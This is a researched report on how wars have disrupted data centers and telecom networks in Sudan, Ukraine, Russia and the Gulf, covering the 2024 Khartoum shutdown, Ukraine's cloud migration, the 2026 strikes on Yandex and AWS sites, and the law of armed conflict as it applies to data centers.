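
Sudan's three main mobile operators, Zain, MTN and Sudani, ran their networks from data centers in central Khartoum. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) controlled that part of the city from the first day of the war, April 15, 2023, according to Radio Dabanga's *RSF denies being behind communication blackout in Sudan*. Yet the main data center ran without disruption for months amid the fighting, Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada write in *Internet Lifeline Sudan* (2024), a paper for the Dutch research institute Clingendael. They suggest that both sides may have thought the networks worth preserving, if only for their own use.

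This arrangement ended in a dispute over Darfur, the western region that the RSF largely controls. Many towns there had been without a network for months. The RSF blamed the army, while a telecom official blamed a lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions. According to industry sources in Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024), RSF soldiers threatened a wider blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur.

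Connections through MTN and Sudatel, the parent company of Sudani, collapsed on the afternoon of Friday, February 2, 2024, according to outside monitors cited in Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* (2024). The two networks together held 74 percent of the internet market, according to the Internet Society (2024). Zain kept working for some days, though it lost service in army-held Port Sudan and River Nile state, and it went down too on February 7. Reuters' sources date the start of the shutdown to February 5, but the monitors' measurements make February 2 more likely.

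Lanfranchi and colleagues estimate that almost 30 million people had no phone or internet service for several weeks. Many Sudanese relied on banking apps because cash was scarce, so they could not buy food or receive money from relatives abroad. In parts of Khartoum, people charged 30 percent to exchange bank transfers for cash. Volunteer kitchens could not pay for supplies, and the government in Port Sudan had to stop issuing passports.

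The partial shutdown needed specialists, but the complete one did not. Cutting off two areas while still serving the rest requires changing the network's settings. Sudan's telecom regulator accused the RSF of forcing Zain's technicians to do this, and a UN fact-finding mission later reported that the RSF had made the company stop its service in Port Sudan, according to *Conflict-related infrastructure damage and other war impacts* (2025), a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Zain's managing director, El Fateh Orwa, said in Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* that a complete shutdown "requires no effort other than shutting down the power generators", and that the RSF had done this.

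The RSF denied it. Mohamed El Mukhtar, legal adviser to the RSF's commander, pointed out that Sudani and MTN had themselves announced technical failures, and accused the air force of bombing telecom buildings and towers. He also argued that the RSF had controlled the sites since the war began and would have cut the service on the first day if it had wanted to.

Industry sources, the UN mission and the timing all suggest that the RSF was responsible, although several of its accusers had reasons to blame it. The regulator answers to the army-backed government, and Orwa is a lieutenant general from the security services. But two separate companies are unlikely to suffer the same technical failure on the same afternoon. The argument about the first day is also weak, since the dispute over Darfur came later. The New Arab's *Sudanese RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan* reports that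 the state news agency and two telecom sources said the RSF had shut down the networks to force a return of service in Darfur. The telecom sources added that it had done no permanent damage.

On February 12, ten days after the shutdown, Sudani's engineers restored part of the network from the company's disaster recovery center in Port Sudan, about 670 kilometers from Khartoum, as Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s internet partially restored* (2024) reported. The connection was poor, and at first it reached mainly the army-held north and east.

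Zain needed 25 days to get back online. It had no comparable center ready, so it rebuilt in Port Sudan and in the cloud. TechInformed reported that Zain moved core services to software that runs on Amazon's cloud, whose data centers are all outside Sudan, and was online again 18 days after signing the contract. A second supplier rebuilt the system of short codes that customers dial to check a balance or buy data, according to TechAfrica News' *Zain Sudan and CSG Restore Essential Services After Data Centre Outage* (2024). Both accounts come from suppliers with a product to sell, but they agree with Zain's announcement that service would return gradually from March 3.

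MTN was still down across the whole country at the end of March, according to *ETC Situation Report #16* (2024) from the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a group of UN and other aid agencies. Full service on all three networks returned only in May, and the Internet Society put the whole disruption at 107 days. The three companies lost their Khartoum sites to the same force in the same week, and their recoveries differed mainly in what each already had in another city. All three had had almost ten months to prepare. They might have put it off because the sites were working and building a second one in wartime is expensive.

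Sudani did not get everything back. An executive told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that the company had lost more than $70 million in the war, along with a Tier IV data center that served government institutions. The Tier IV rating measures how well a data center withstands equipment failures and does not cover soldiers taking control of its generators.

### Legality, staff and control

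The table compares the seizures by who acted and what they gained. The Sudanese row follows the majority account, which the RSF disputes.

| Case | Authority | What stopped | What the actor held afterwards | Return of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOne, 2011 | Federal criminal investigation | Websites of at least 120 companies, by DigitalOne's count | 16 servers, at least one of them for only a day | Days |
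| CyberBunker, 2019 | Criminal investigation, then a trial | The whole site | Building and servers, but few customers' names | None |
| Netherlands, November 2025 | Criminal investigation | Thousands of virtual servers | About 250 servers and their data | None intended |
| Netherlands, May 2026 | Sanctions investigation | The services on more than 800 servers | The servers | None; customers told that their data was lost |
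| Khartoum, 2024 | None | Most phone and internet service in Sudan | Buildings and equipment | 10 days (Sudani, in part) to more than 3 months |

Legal authority affects how long a seizure stays effective, as well as whether it is justified. If a hosting company rebuilt its service after a police raid, it would risk another raid, its operators would risk prison, and other data centers would be wary of renting to it. Sudani's engineers were free to rebuild their service in Port Sudan, with the regulator's support. Lanfranchi and colleagues argue that deliberate shutdowns in Sudan amounted to denying humanitarian aid, and so violated international law. That gave the operators a strong case, but no court could enforce it inside Khartoum, so the rebuilt service did more for customers.

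The Dutch minister warned that strict national rules on hosting companies could push illegal hosts into other European countries, from which they could still reach Dutch victims.

Neither the FBI nor the RSF needed the operator's staff to stop a service. The FBI's agents would have benefited from somebody who could identify a server, and the RSF needed Zain's technicians to cut off particular areas. Staff were needed most for restarting. Orwa said the network could return as soon as Zain's team had access to its controls, but that a long delay would make the restart more difficult. An AI data center would probably be harder to restart than a telecom site, because its chips can't run until its liquid cooling works.

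The RSF's gains from the sites are uncertain. Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan allow the bypass of regulations* (2024) lists possible benefits of controlling telecom infrastructure, including access to data, wiretapping and money from the operators. There is more evidence that the sites gave the RSF bargaining power, but that faded quickly. Once Sudani was serving the north and east from Port Sudan, the shutdown hit places like Khartoum and Gezira state hardest, and the RSF itself held much of that territory. A telecom engineer told Radio Dabanga that both armies had their own communications, so the shutdown mainly hurt civilians.

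The police could accept a total loss of service because they wanted it, or because the affected customers had little power to object. The RSF could accept it because its fighters did not depend on the network. An occupier that wants the service for itself, as Russian forces did with the networks they took over in Kherson in 2022, has to keep the equipment running and find people willing to operate it.

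## Ukraine's data centers and networks in 2022

Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia aimed a cruise missile at a government data center. In occupied Kherson that year, its forces took over internet providers and kept them running. Ukraine's central government services survived, usually credited to officials having moved the data abroad in time, though the dates only partly support this explanation. The clearest evidence of what strikes do to data centers comes from 2026, when Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's.

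### Servers in government buildings

Before the invasion, a data protection law barred Ukrainian authorities from storing or processing data in a public cloud, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Ministries ran their systems on servers in their own buildings. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Computer Weekly's *Nature of cyber war evolving in real time, says Microsoft president* (2022) that the whole government still worked this way a week before the war. This makes some sense in peacetime, because the state keeps legal and physical control of its records, but once the war began it left them at fixed addresses within range of Russian missiles.

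Parliament had been considering a cloud bill since December 2019. An early draft would have banned cloud storage outside Ukraine, which would have prevented moving data abroad for safety in a war. The European Business Association, which lobbies for companies in Ukraine, objected, and lawmakers resolved the issue before the final vote. The bill passed with 232 votes in favor. Microsoft dates the change in the law to February 17, 2022, a week before the invasion.

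The president did not sign the law until mid-March, as The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services* reported. On March 18 parliament announced a second law, which let state bodies use cloud servers abroad for their information systems and public registers (Verkhovna Rada, *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law*, 2022). It also covered backup copies, according to BRDO, the Ukrainian policy office that drafted it. Officials seem not to have waited for either law, because the copying was well under way by then.

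### Moving the records abroad

On February 24, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London, and they wrote on paper which records the state needed most. The Los Angeles Times article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) lists the population register, land and property ownership, tax payments, bank records, education registers and anti-corruption databases.

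AWS then flew Snowballs, which are rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices, from Dublin to Kraków. They arrived on Saturday morning and reached their destinations in Ukraine that night, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Maxwell's team told The Stack that the first shipment was three devices, each of which holds up to 80 terabytes. AWS eventually moved more than 10 petabytes, enough to fill 125 Snowballs. Much of the data therefore traveled over secure network links instead.

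Amazon and Microsoft count the ministries they helped differently. Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* gives Amazon's 2022 figure as 27 ministries and 18 universities. By April 2023 Amazon counted 42 "government authorities" and 24 universities. Microsoft reported that it had helped 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies, through free services worth $107 million. It said that transferring many of the government's most important systems took ten weeks. But in ITPro's *Microsoft says it's provided over $100 million in tech support*, Smith said Microsoft had moved 16 of 17 ministries. These figures can't simply be added, since a ministry may have used both companies, and Amazon's 27 probably included bodies that were not ministries.

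Banks also moved their systems. PrivatBank, which serves about 40 percent of Ukrainians, had 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data on 3,500 servers in Ukraine. Its staff and AWS moved the applications and data in less than 45 days. The bank's head of IT said the bank wanted to depend less on hardware that the war could destroy and did not expect to go back.

By early 2025 more than 100 state registers and other systems were in the cloud, according to a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, quoted in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. A new government resolution similarly allowed agencies to leave those systems abroad after the war.

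### The missile strike

Microsoft, the main source for the strike, wrote that Russia "targeted Ukraine's governmental data center in an early cruise missile attack" and mentioned the attack once more without adding detail. It did not name the site, give a date, describe any damage or say whether the missile hit.

Ukrainian officials do not appear to have confirmed the strike publicly. Fedorov later wrote that the government had expected Russia to target information systems first, but he gave cyberwar as the reason, not missiles. The government may have had good reason for silence, since confirming a hit would let Russia know whether it needed to fire again.

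White's *How the cloud saved Ukraine's data from Russian attacks* dates the strike to dawn on February 24 and says the data had left the country a week earlier. But it relies on Microsoft's report, which gives no date for the strike and says the government was still running entirely on its own servers a week before the invasion.

Russia also attacked the Ukrainian government's computers with software. On February 23, hours before the troops crossed the border, Microsoft detected Foxblade, a wiper (a program that destroys the data on a computer's disks). The report counts 19 government and infrastructure organizations among its targets, while Smith spoke of more than 300. By June Russia had used eight wipers against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. *The War in Cyberspace* (Dubov, 2022) reports three times as many cyberattacks in the first month of the war as in the same period a year earlier.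 Some succeeded, but Microsoft judged that the defenses had held far more often than they failed. The Ukrainian government authorized Microsoft to switch on a protective setting remotely on devices across the country, so that administrators did not have to travel to each machine in a war zone.

### Why the government kept working

Microsoft gives the move to the cloud as one reason the missile and the wipers had limited effect. This explanation calls for some caution because Microsoft had just donated the cloud services and sells them to other governments. The timing is a bigger problem. If the missile landed on the first day, Amazon's devices were still two days from arriving and Microsoft had had at most a week since parliament's vote, so very little data could have been safe abroad by then.

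Other things probably mattered more than the cloud in the first days. Ministries ran their own server rooms, so no single building held all the government's systems, and the missile may have done little damage. The cloud probably mattered more in the months that followed, when copies of the most important registers were already in other countries and would have survived a second or third strike.

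If Russia had destroyed a ministry's server room a few weeks earlier, any register without a second copy would have been lost. South Korea lost its civil servants' documents this way in the Daejeon fire, which was not an attack. Some Ukrainian ministries may have had backups in another building in the country, but Russian missiles could have reached that too. Losing the population register would have made it hard for people to prove who they were. Maxwell worried most about land. He told the Los Angeles Times that invaders have often staged a vote and handed property to their friends, and that an owner who fled can reclaim a house much more easily if an untouched record of ownership exists.

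Services also declined even though the central registers survived. People still needed an internet connection or a working local office to use a register, wherever it was hosted. According to the OECD, by May 2022 one in five of the offices where Ukrainians use government services in person had been damaged or destroyed. Data transmission had worsened by an average of 13 percent over fixed networks and 26 percent over mobile ones.

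### Kherson under occupation

Russian troops took Kherson, a regional capital in southern Ukraine, on March 1, 2022, and held it until November. Keeping the local internet providers running was useful to them. At the end of April the region lost almost all its internet connections. When service came back about a day later, some of the traffic passed through Miranda Media, a telecom company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and then through Russian networks. The traffic returned to Ukrainian routes within days, but went through Russia again from the end of May. Ukrainian officials accused the occupiers of coercing the providers' staff into making the change.

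Customers kept the same cables and often the same provider, but their traffic fell under Russian censorship and surveillance. An occupier can impose this through a small provider by controlling a few people and machines, because the provider's routers determine which larger network carries its customers' traffic. The occupier doesn't need to understand the rest of the installation if the existing staff keep maintaining it.

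The same occupation also included a failed takeover at Kherson National Technical University, which had a data center on the second floor of its main building. The drives held research archives, staff files and lists of people liable for military service, and their exposure could have endangered hundreds of families. Microsoft's *Digital fortress* recounts how the university's IT staff got the data out. An employee first burned the paper records. The staff could not carry the servers out unnoticed, so they decided to send everything to Microsoft's cloud over the internet while the local providers still worked.

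The occupiers already had access to local routers, so a sudden surge in traffic might have exposed the staff, who worked mostly at night. The providers, by then under Russian control, limited the speed of each connection, which at one point fell to 10 megabits per second. At that speed, a single connection would have taken about six months to send the university's 20 terabytes. But the providers did not limit the number of connections, and Oleh Artemenko, an engineer cut off on the other side of the river, split the data into thousands of pieces and sent many at once. He checked each part in the cloud before destroying the original. A colleague still in the city passed through checkpoints every day to work on the machines and carried out encryption keys on portable drives.

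When soldiers reached the server room, they found the machines locked. Artemenko's team watched them through cameras it had moved to a hidden wireless channel. The soldiers took the memory, processors, network cards and small solid-state drives but left the heavy hard drives. The occupation authorities then set up a copy of the university under a former staff member, but the real administration controlled the accounts from elsewhere and canceled the ones it no longer trusted.

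Microsoft concludes that physically seizing an organization's servers no longer means controlling the organization. That was true of the university, which could move its data and accounts out of the city and whose leadership now works in Khmelnytskyi, but not of the providers, whose main assets were cables running to people's homes. Those cables couldn't be moved, so whoever held Kherson and had somebody to run the routers controlled the network.

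Taking over a provider therefore gave Russia a working service under its own rules, but only for as long as its army stayed. A missile strike leaves the attacker with no service to run, but it needs no one's cooperation and can reach a city far behind the front. The militia that shut down Khartoum's telecom data centers in 2024 also ended up with no service to run, although it had held the buildings and staff for months.

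### Strikes on data centers in 2026

Russia hit Ukrainian telecom sites throughout the war, but data centers in Kyiv became a regular target only in 2026. On July 2 a missile attack damaged one where several internet providers kept their central equipment. Interfax-Ukraine's *Some Kyiv residents left without fixed internet* reported faults at Undernet, Faust, IBnet, X-com and Vodafone that morning, while Lanet, Triolan and other providers in the city worked normally.

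The larger campaign began on September 23 with a drone attack that left about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv with internet problems. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*, Anatolii Frolenkov of 1-IX, a company where networks exchange traffic, called it the start of a phase in which Russia was "systematically" taking out this infrastructure. The table gives the best-documented cases, drawn from that report and three 2026 articles: Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* and Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center*.

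| Date | Company | What happened to its Kyiv site | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Utels, internet provider | Damage and loss of power | Most customers back in about two hours |
| September 23 | MiroHost, hosting company | Destroyed | 90 to 95 percent of customers unaffected, since they used infrastructure outside Ukraine |
| September 25 | Datagroup, internet provider | Damaged, then under repair | Ran on from backup sites |
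| September 26 | Cosmonova, data center operator | Shut down | Several television channels interrupted |
| October 18–19 | Datagroup again | Destroyed beyond repair | Ran on from backup sites |

The companies reported most of these losses themselves. Datagroup did not say how many customers used the building or whether the move to backup sites caused any outage. Russian strikes between September 23 and October 8 damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

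Less evidence supports the Russian claims. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) adds up the Defense Ministry's announcements for October, and CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports the ministry's claim of a drone strike on a data center in Dnipro on the night of December 2 but gives no information on the damage. The ministry says that the sites process intelligence for the Ukrainian army. Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, calls them critical civilian infrastructure that delivers warnings of incoming missiles. The legality of the strikes depends on this dispute. Outsiders have not been able to verify the military use, and the ministry weakened its case on September 27 by posting a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!"

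Oksana Ferchuk, the digital minister, said in UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged* that many of the city's data centers had stopped working while government services carried on from copies abroad and in underground sites. Her account is broadly right, but some state services did stop after the strikes, according to Melnyk's *Які ризики має перенесення держсервісів за кордон через атаки РФ на дата-центри* (2026). In the same article, Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads an alliance for digital sovereignty, warns that Ukraine risks losing control of critical data if it moves all of it abroad instead of keeping only a reserve there. Ukraine's old law was meant to prevent that loss of control.

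Private companies fared less evenly. Ferchuk's deputy, Vitalii Balashov, said in InternetUA's *Під землю, за кордон, у хмару* (2026) that the strikes hurt companies most if they kept everything in one data center. An information board in one city might turn out to run on a server in Kyiv. Most companies saved their customers' data, and those that had duplicated their systems got through much more easily. Frolenkov said many providers can't afford enough duplication.

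### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Ukraine answered in October with strikes on larger sites. Within four days, drones hit three data centers of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Татар-информ's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* puts the Sasovo site at about 12 megawatts, Kaluga at 63 and Vladimir at about 40. Sasovo stopped completely on October 8, Kaluga lost part of its capacity the next night, and Vladimir stopped on October 11. Ukraine also hit sites of the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte.

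Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but not three at once, according to the Associated Press story *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026). The strikes disrupted banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and some court hearings. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that the sites Ukraine struck that month held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Most services were back by November 11, though full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest is permanently lost because the drives were too badly damaged and the customers had no backup on the platform. Yandex now turns backup on by default.

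The Associated Press contrasts Ukraine's copies abroad with Russia's insistence on keeping all data at home. Russia was therefore in much the position Ukraine had been in before moving data abroad in 2022, though Yandex's sites were far enough apart for most of its services to recover. Russian companies have started looking for backup space in Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Putin has also ordered private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for Russian online services. Once a government commission requests that capacity, an operator has 24 hours to hand it over, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Here too the state controls data centers through their operators, but it does so by decree on its own territory and doesn't need to send in soldiers.

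The attacks seem to have done less harm to AI than observers first thought. Tom's Hardware thought the two supercomputers at Sasovo were unlikely to have survived, and a Russian internet activist told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia far behind in AI. Yandex later said that the supercomputers at two of the damaged sites were unharmed and that it had moved them, according to Економічна правда's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*, which cited Reuters. Yandex has an interest in reassuring investors, so its statement is not conclusive, but it is plausible because damage to part of a building or its power supply can stop every machine inside without breaking most of them.

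### Differences of scale

Ukraine's government servers were in rooms in ministries, and the data centers that Datagroup and Cosmonova lost were in office buildings. All of these were far smaller than hyperscale facilities. Yandex's Kaluga site barely qualifies as hyperscale, with 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Colossus 2 has about twenty times its capacity.

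The lesson about copies applies at any size, and model weights are small enough to move quickly. Kherson's engineers got 20 terabytes out while the occupier was slowing down their network. A company that saw an army coming could presumably send its weights abroad in hours, if it had not done so already. But an emergency evacuation would break RAND's limits on copying weights, which are meant to prevent theft. To protect its weights against both invasion and theft, a developer would have to place a second, equally well-guarded copy in another country beforehand.

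AWS took on the work of PrivatBank's 3,500 servers in a few weeks because a large cloud has that much ordinary computing capacity to spare. AI chips are scarce, though, and few companies could lend thousands of them at any price.

For an occupier, a hyperscale data center would be more like the university than like Kherson's internet providers, because engineers in other cities could lock the machines. The occupier might then take the parts worth carrying, as the soldiers did in the server room. In an AI data center, those parts would include the chips.

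## The 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disabled much of Amazon's cloud in both countries, and in September the company said that some of its customers' data was permanently lost. Iran does not appear to have tried to occupy any American data center in the Gulf, and it never controlled any of the servers.

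### The first two days

The war began on February 28 with American and Israeli air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, including the UAE and Bahrain, which host American bases. AWS had run a region in Bahrain since 2019 and another in the UAE since 2022. The UAE region has three availability zones.

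IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the notices Amazon posted during the outage. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, March 1, objects struck a data center in one of the UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the building's power, including its generators, so the data center could not run on backup power as dozens of sites in Virginia had during a grid fault. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

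The region kept working at first. Within about an hour and 40 minutes, engineers had directed most services away from the affected zone. Amazon's storage service, S3, which the company had designed to survive the complete loss of one zone, worked normally. Customers who already ran their applications in several zones noticed no disruption, but others had to start replacement servers in the two remaining zones, where high demand made some server types hard to get.

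At about 10 a.m. on Monday, roughly 17 hours after the first hit, Amazon reported new connection problems and soon confirmed that a second UAE zone had lost power. According to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by Amazon's customer Alkira, the trouble in Bahrain began within minutes of that notice. All of this happened on March 1 in the US Pacific time that Amazon uses, which is probably why accounts of the strikes give different dates.

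Losing the second zone did far more harm than losing the first. S3 requests failed at high rates, and so did the web console customers use to manage their systems. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the third zone, where existing servers kept running. Services that span a whole region usually keep copies of their records in every zone and need most of the copies to agree before accepting a change, which is probably why one healthy zone could not keep them running.

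Late on March 2, Pacific time, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had struck near one in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted that this was Amazon's first confirmation of direct hits. Amazon described the damage only in general terms, citing structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

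Engineers changed the S3 software to run on what was left instead of waiting for repairs. By March 3, customers could save new files and read them back. Files saved before the strikes still depended on the damaged buildings.

The outage disrupted consumer services. Kahn (2026) reported failures in banking and payments, and NDTV listed Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank among those affected. Food-delivery apps also failed. Amazon's advice to customers changed as its position worsened. On Sunday it told them to use another zone, on Monday to use another region, "ideally in Europe", and by Tuesday it strongly recommended moving their workloads out of the Middle East at once.

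### Recovery, month by month

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time increased quickly. On March 1 it expected recovery to take several hours, and the next day at least a day. It then called the recovery "prolonged". After March 3 it sent most updates directly to the affected customers, so less is publicly known about the following months.

Alkira noticed trouble in a second Bahrain zone from March 23, while *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates it to April and says it took the whole region offline. Both dates may be right, since SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain in both months. On April 30, Amazon said that restoring the UAE region would take several months. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) counted 37 services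 the company still listed as disrupted and reported that Amazon had suspended billing there.

On September 15 Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain, where damage to several zones exceeded what the region's redundancy could withstand. It continued work on the other two UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a notice in which the company said that most customers had by then restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, but Amazon did not say how many had not.

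| Date (2026) | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One zone hit and without power; two working | Working |
| March 2 | Two zones down; the third runs but cannot start new servers | One zone damaged |
| March 23 | Recovery under way | Trouble in a second zone, by Alkira's log |
| April 30 | 37 services disrupted; "several months" to recover | Disrupted |
| September 15 | Data held only in one zone lost; work on the other two continues | Data held only in the region lost |
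| Late October | Parts still down; no date for full service | Still down; next update due in early 2027 |

Amazon has not explained in detail why recovery has taken so long. The fighting is one likely reason, since the company said it was putting its staff's safety first and the truce did not hold. Supply problems may be another. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the high volume of data center construction worldwide and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have delayed other projects in the Gulf.

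### Later strikes and threats

Ten days after the first strikes, Iran's military command announced that it was expanding its "legitimate targets". In late March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which claimed the attacks, listed 18 companies as potential targets. Seventeen were American, including Google, Meta and Apple, and the other was G42, an AI company from the UAE.

On April 2 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). It also claimed a hit on an Oracle data center in Dubai. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reported that Dubai's government denied the Dubai strike and that Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecom company that works with AWS. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

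The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but were exchanging fire again by July. On July 21 the IRGC said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. According to BTW Media, Amazon's status page showed no new effect. The region was already down, so a real hit would not have interrupted service.

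SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the IRGC.

In the fall, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, told governments and investors in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran (Mehr News, *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI*). In late November, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened the data centers that American companies are building in the region if President Trump resumed the war, and predicted an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei offered no evidence and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world's data center market by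 2030. Iran has shown that it can disable a cloud region, but causing a depression would take far more.

### Iran's reasons and the question of military use

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. It instead presented the April attack as retaliation for the assassination of Iranians, and the July attack as a response to American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

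Iran stood to gain from the strikes even if the servers held no military files. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that the strikes hurt American allies in the Gulf, used up their air defense missiles and imposed costs on companies that drive the US stock market.

Amazon shares a Pentagon contract for cloud services with Microsoft, Google and Oracle. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis, found no public evidence that any military used the sites Iran hit or that the strikes hampered any military. The Intercept (2026) could not establish either point. Pentagon rules require contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception.

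Just Security argues that armed forces are more likely to use these sites for AI processing than for storage, because they want computing close to the fighting to save time. That is plausible for systems that must react at once, but weaker for language models, which take far longer to write an answer than to send it across an ocean. Israel also reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, despite the distance. The armies in a war therefore do not necessarily use the data centers near it.

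### When a data center is a military objective

Under the law of war, any building that is not a military objective is a civilian object, and an army may not attack it. A data center is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that Iran, Israel and the United States never joined, but according to Just Security, customary law binds them to the same rules.

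The contribution can be indirect, but it has to be real. A site that processes intelligence, helps plan operations or runs military AI would qualify, but storing personnel files for park rangers would not be enough. Each site is judged by what it does or will do, so Amazon's Pentagon contract does not make all of its buildings targets. A data center that once trained a military model but now does nothing for the armed forces is not a military objective.

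Just Security argues that a strike usually offers a definite, though smaller, advantage even if the military has copies of its data elsewhere. This seems generous to the attacker. Amazon redirected most services from the first zone in under two hours, and a military customer with servers in two regions might have lost almost nothing. At some point the advantage becomes hypothetical and no longer meets the definition.

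The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a site is a military target must treat it as civilian. Doubt is a matter of degree, and commanders may weigh how valuable the target would be, how likely they are to be right and how many civilians would suffer if they were wrong, but they must do so before they fire. Iran's stated aim of finding out what the data centers did would reverse that order. According to Just Security, Iran more likely attacked because it believed the United States might be using them, which leaves open how good its information was.

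Boulanin, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2026), thought the site was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious. It calls the case for treating a data center as a military objective "a serious one" if the center materially supports intelligence, planning or targeting, but says the public record does not establish this for the sites in the UAE and Bahrain. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also accepts that a site with both civilian and military users may be a legitimate target, and warns that such strikes can widen a war.

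Mehr News, an Iranian agency, gave Iran's side of the argument in November, writing that a data center serving both the economy and military purposes no longer has civilian immunity. This is close to UNIDIR's statement of the law, but it leaves out the second condition, the definite advantage. It also assumes that the Amazon sites had military users. Most of the disagreement is about whether they did, which only Amazon and its customers could settle.

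### Proportionality and precautions

Even when a target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about how these rules apply when soldiers and civilians share a building.

Suppose an army uses one of the 100 racks in a data hall. Everyone agrees that the whole building becomes a military objective. The United States and Israel would leave the other 99 racks out of the calculation of civilian harm, because no bomb could hit that rack without hitting the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count them as civilian losses and expect the attacker to look for a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against the military's servers. On either view, harm to people in and around the building and to other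 buildings nearby still counts.

Harm caused later by the loss of a service is harder to assess. If an outage foreseeably cut off critical medical care and patients died, the attacker would have to count those deaths. Losing access to a banking app, as customers in Dubai did, would not count unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the rules protect data itself as an object. This question matters a great deal in Bahrain, where customers permanently lost data.

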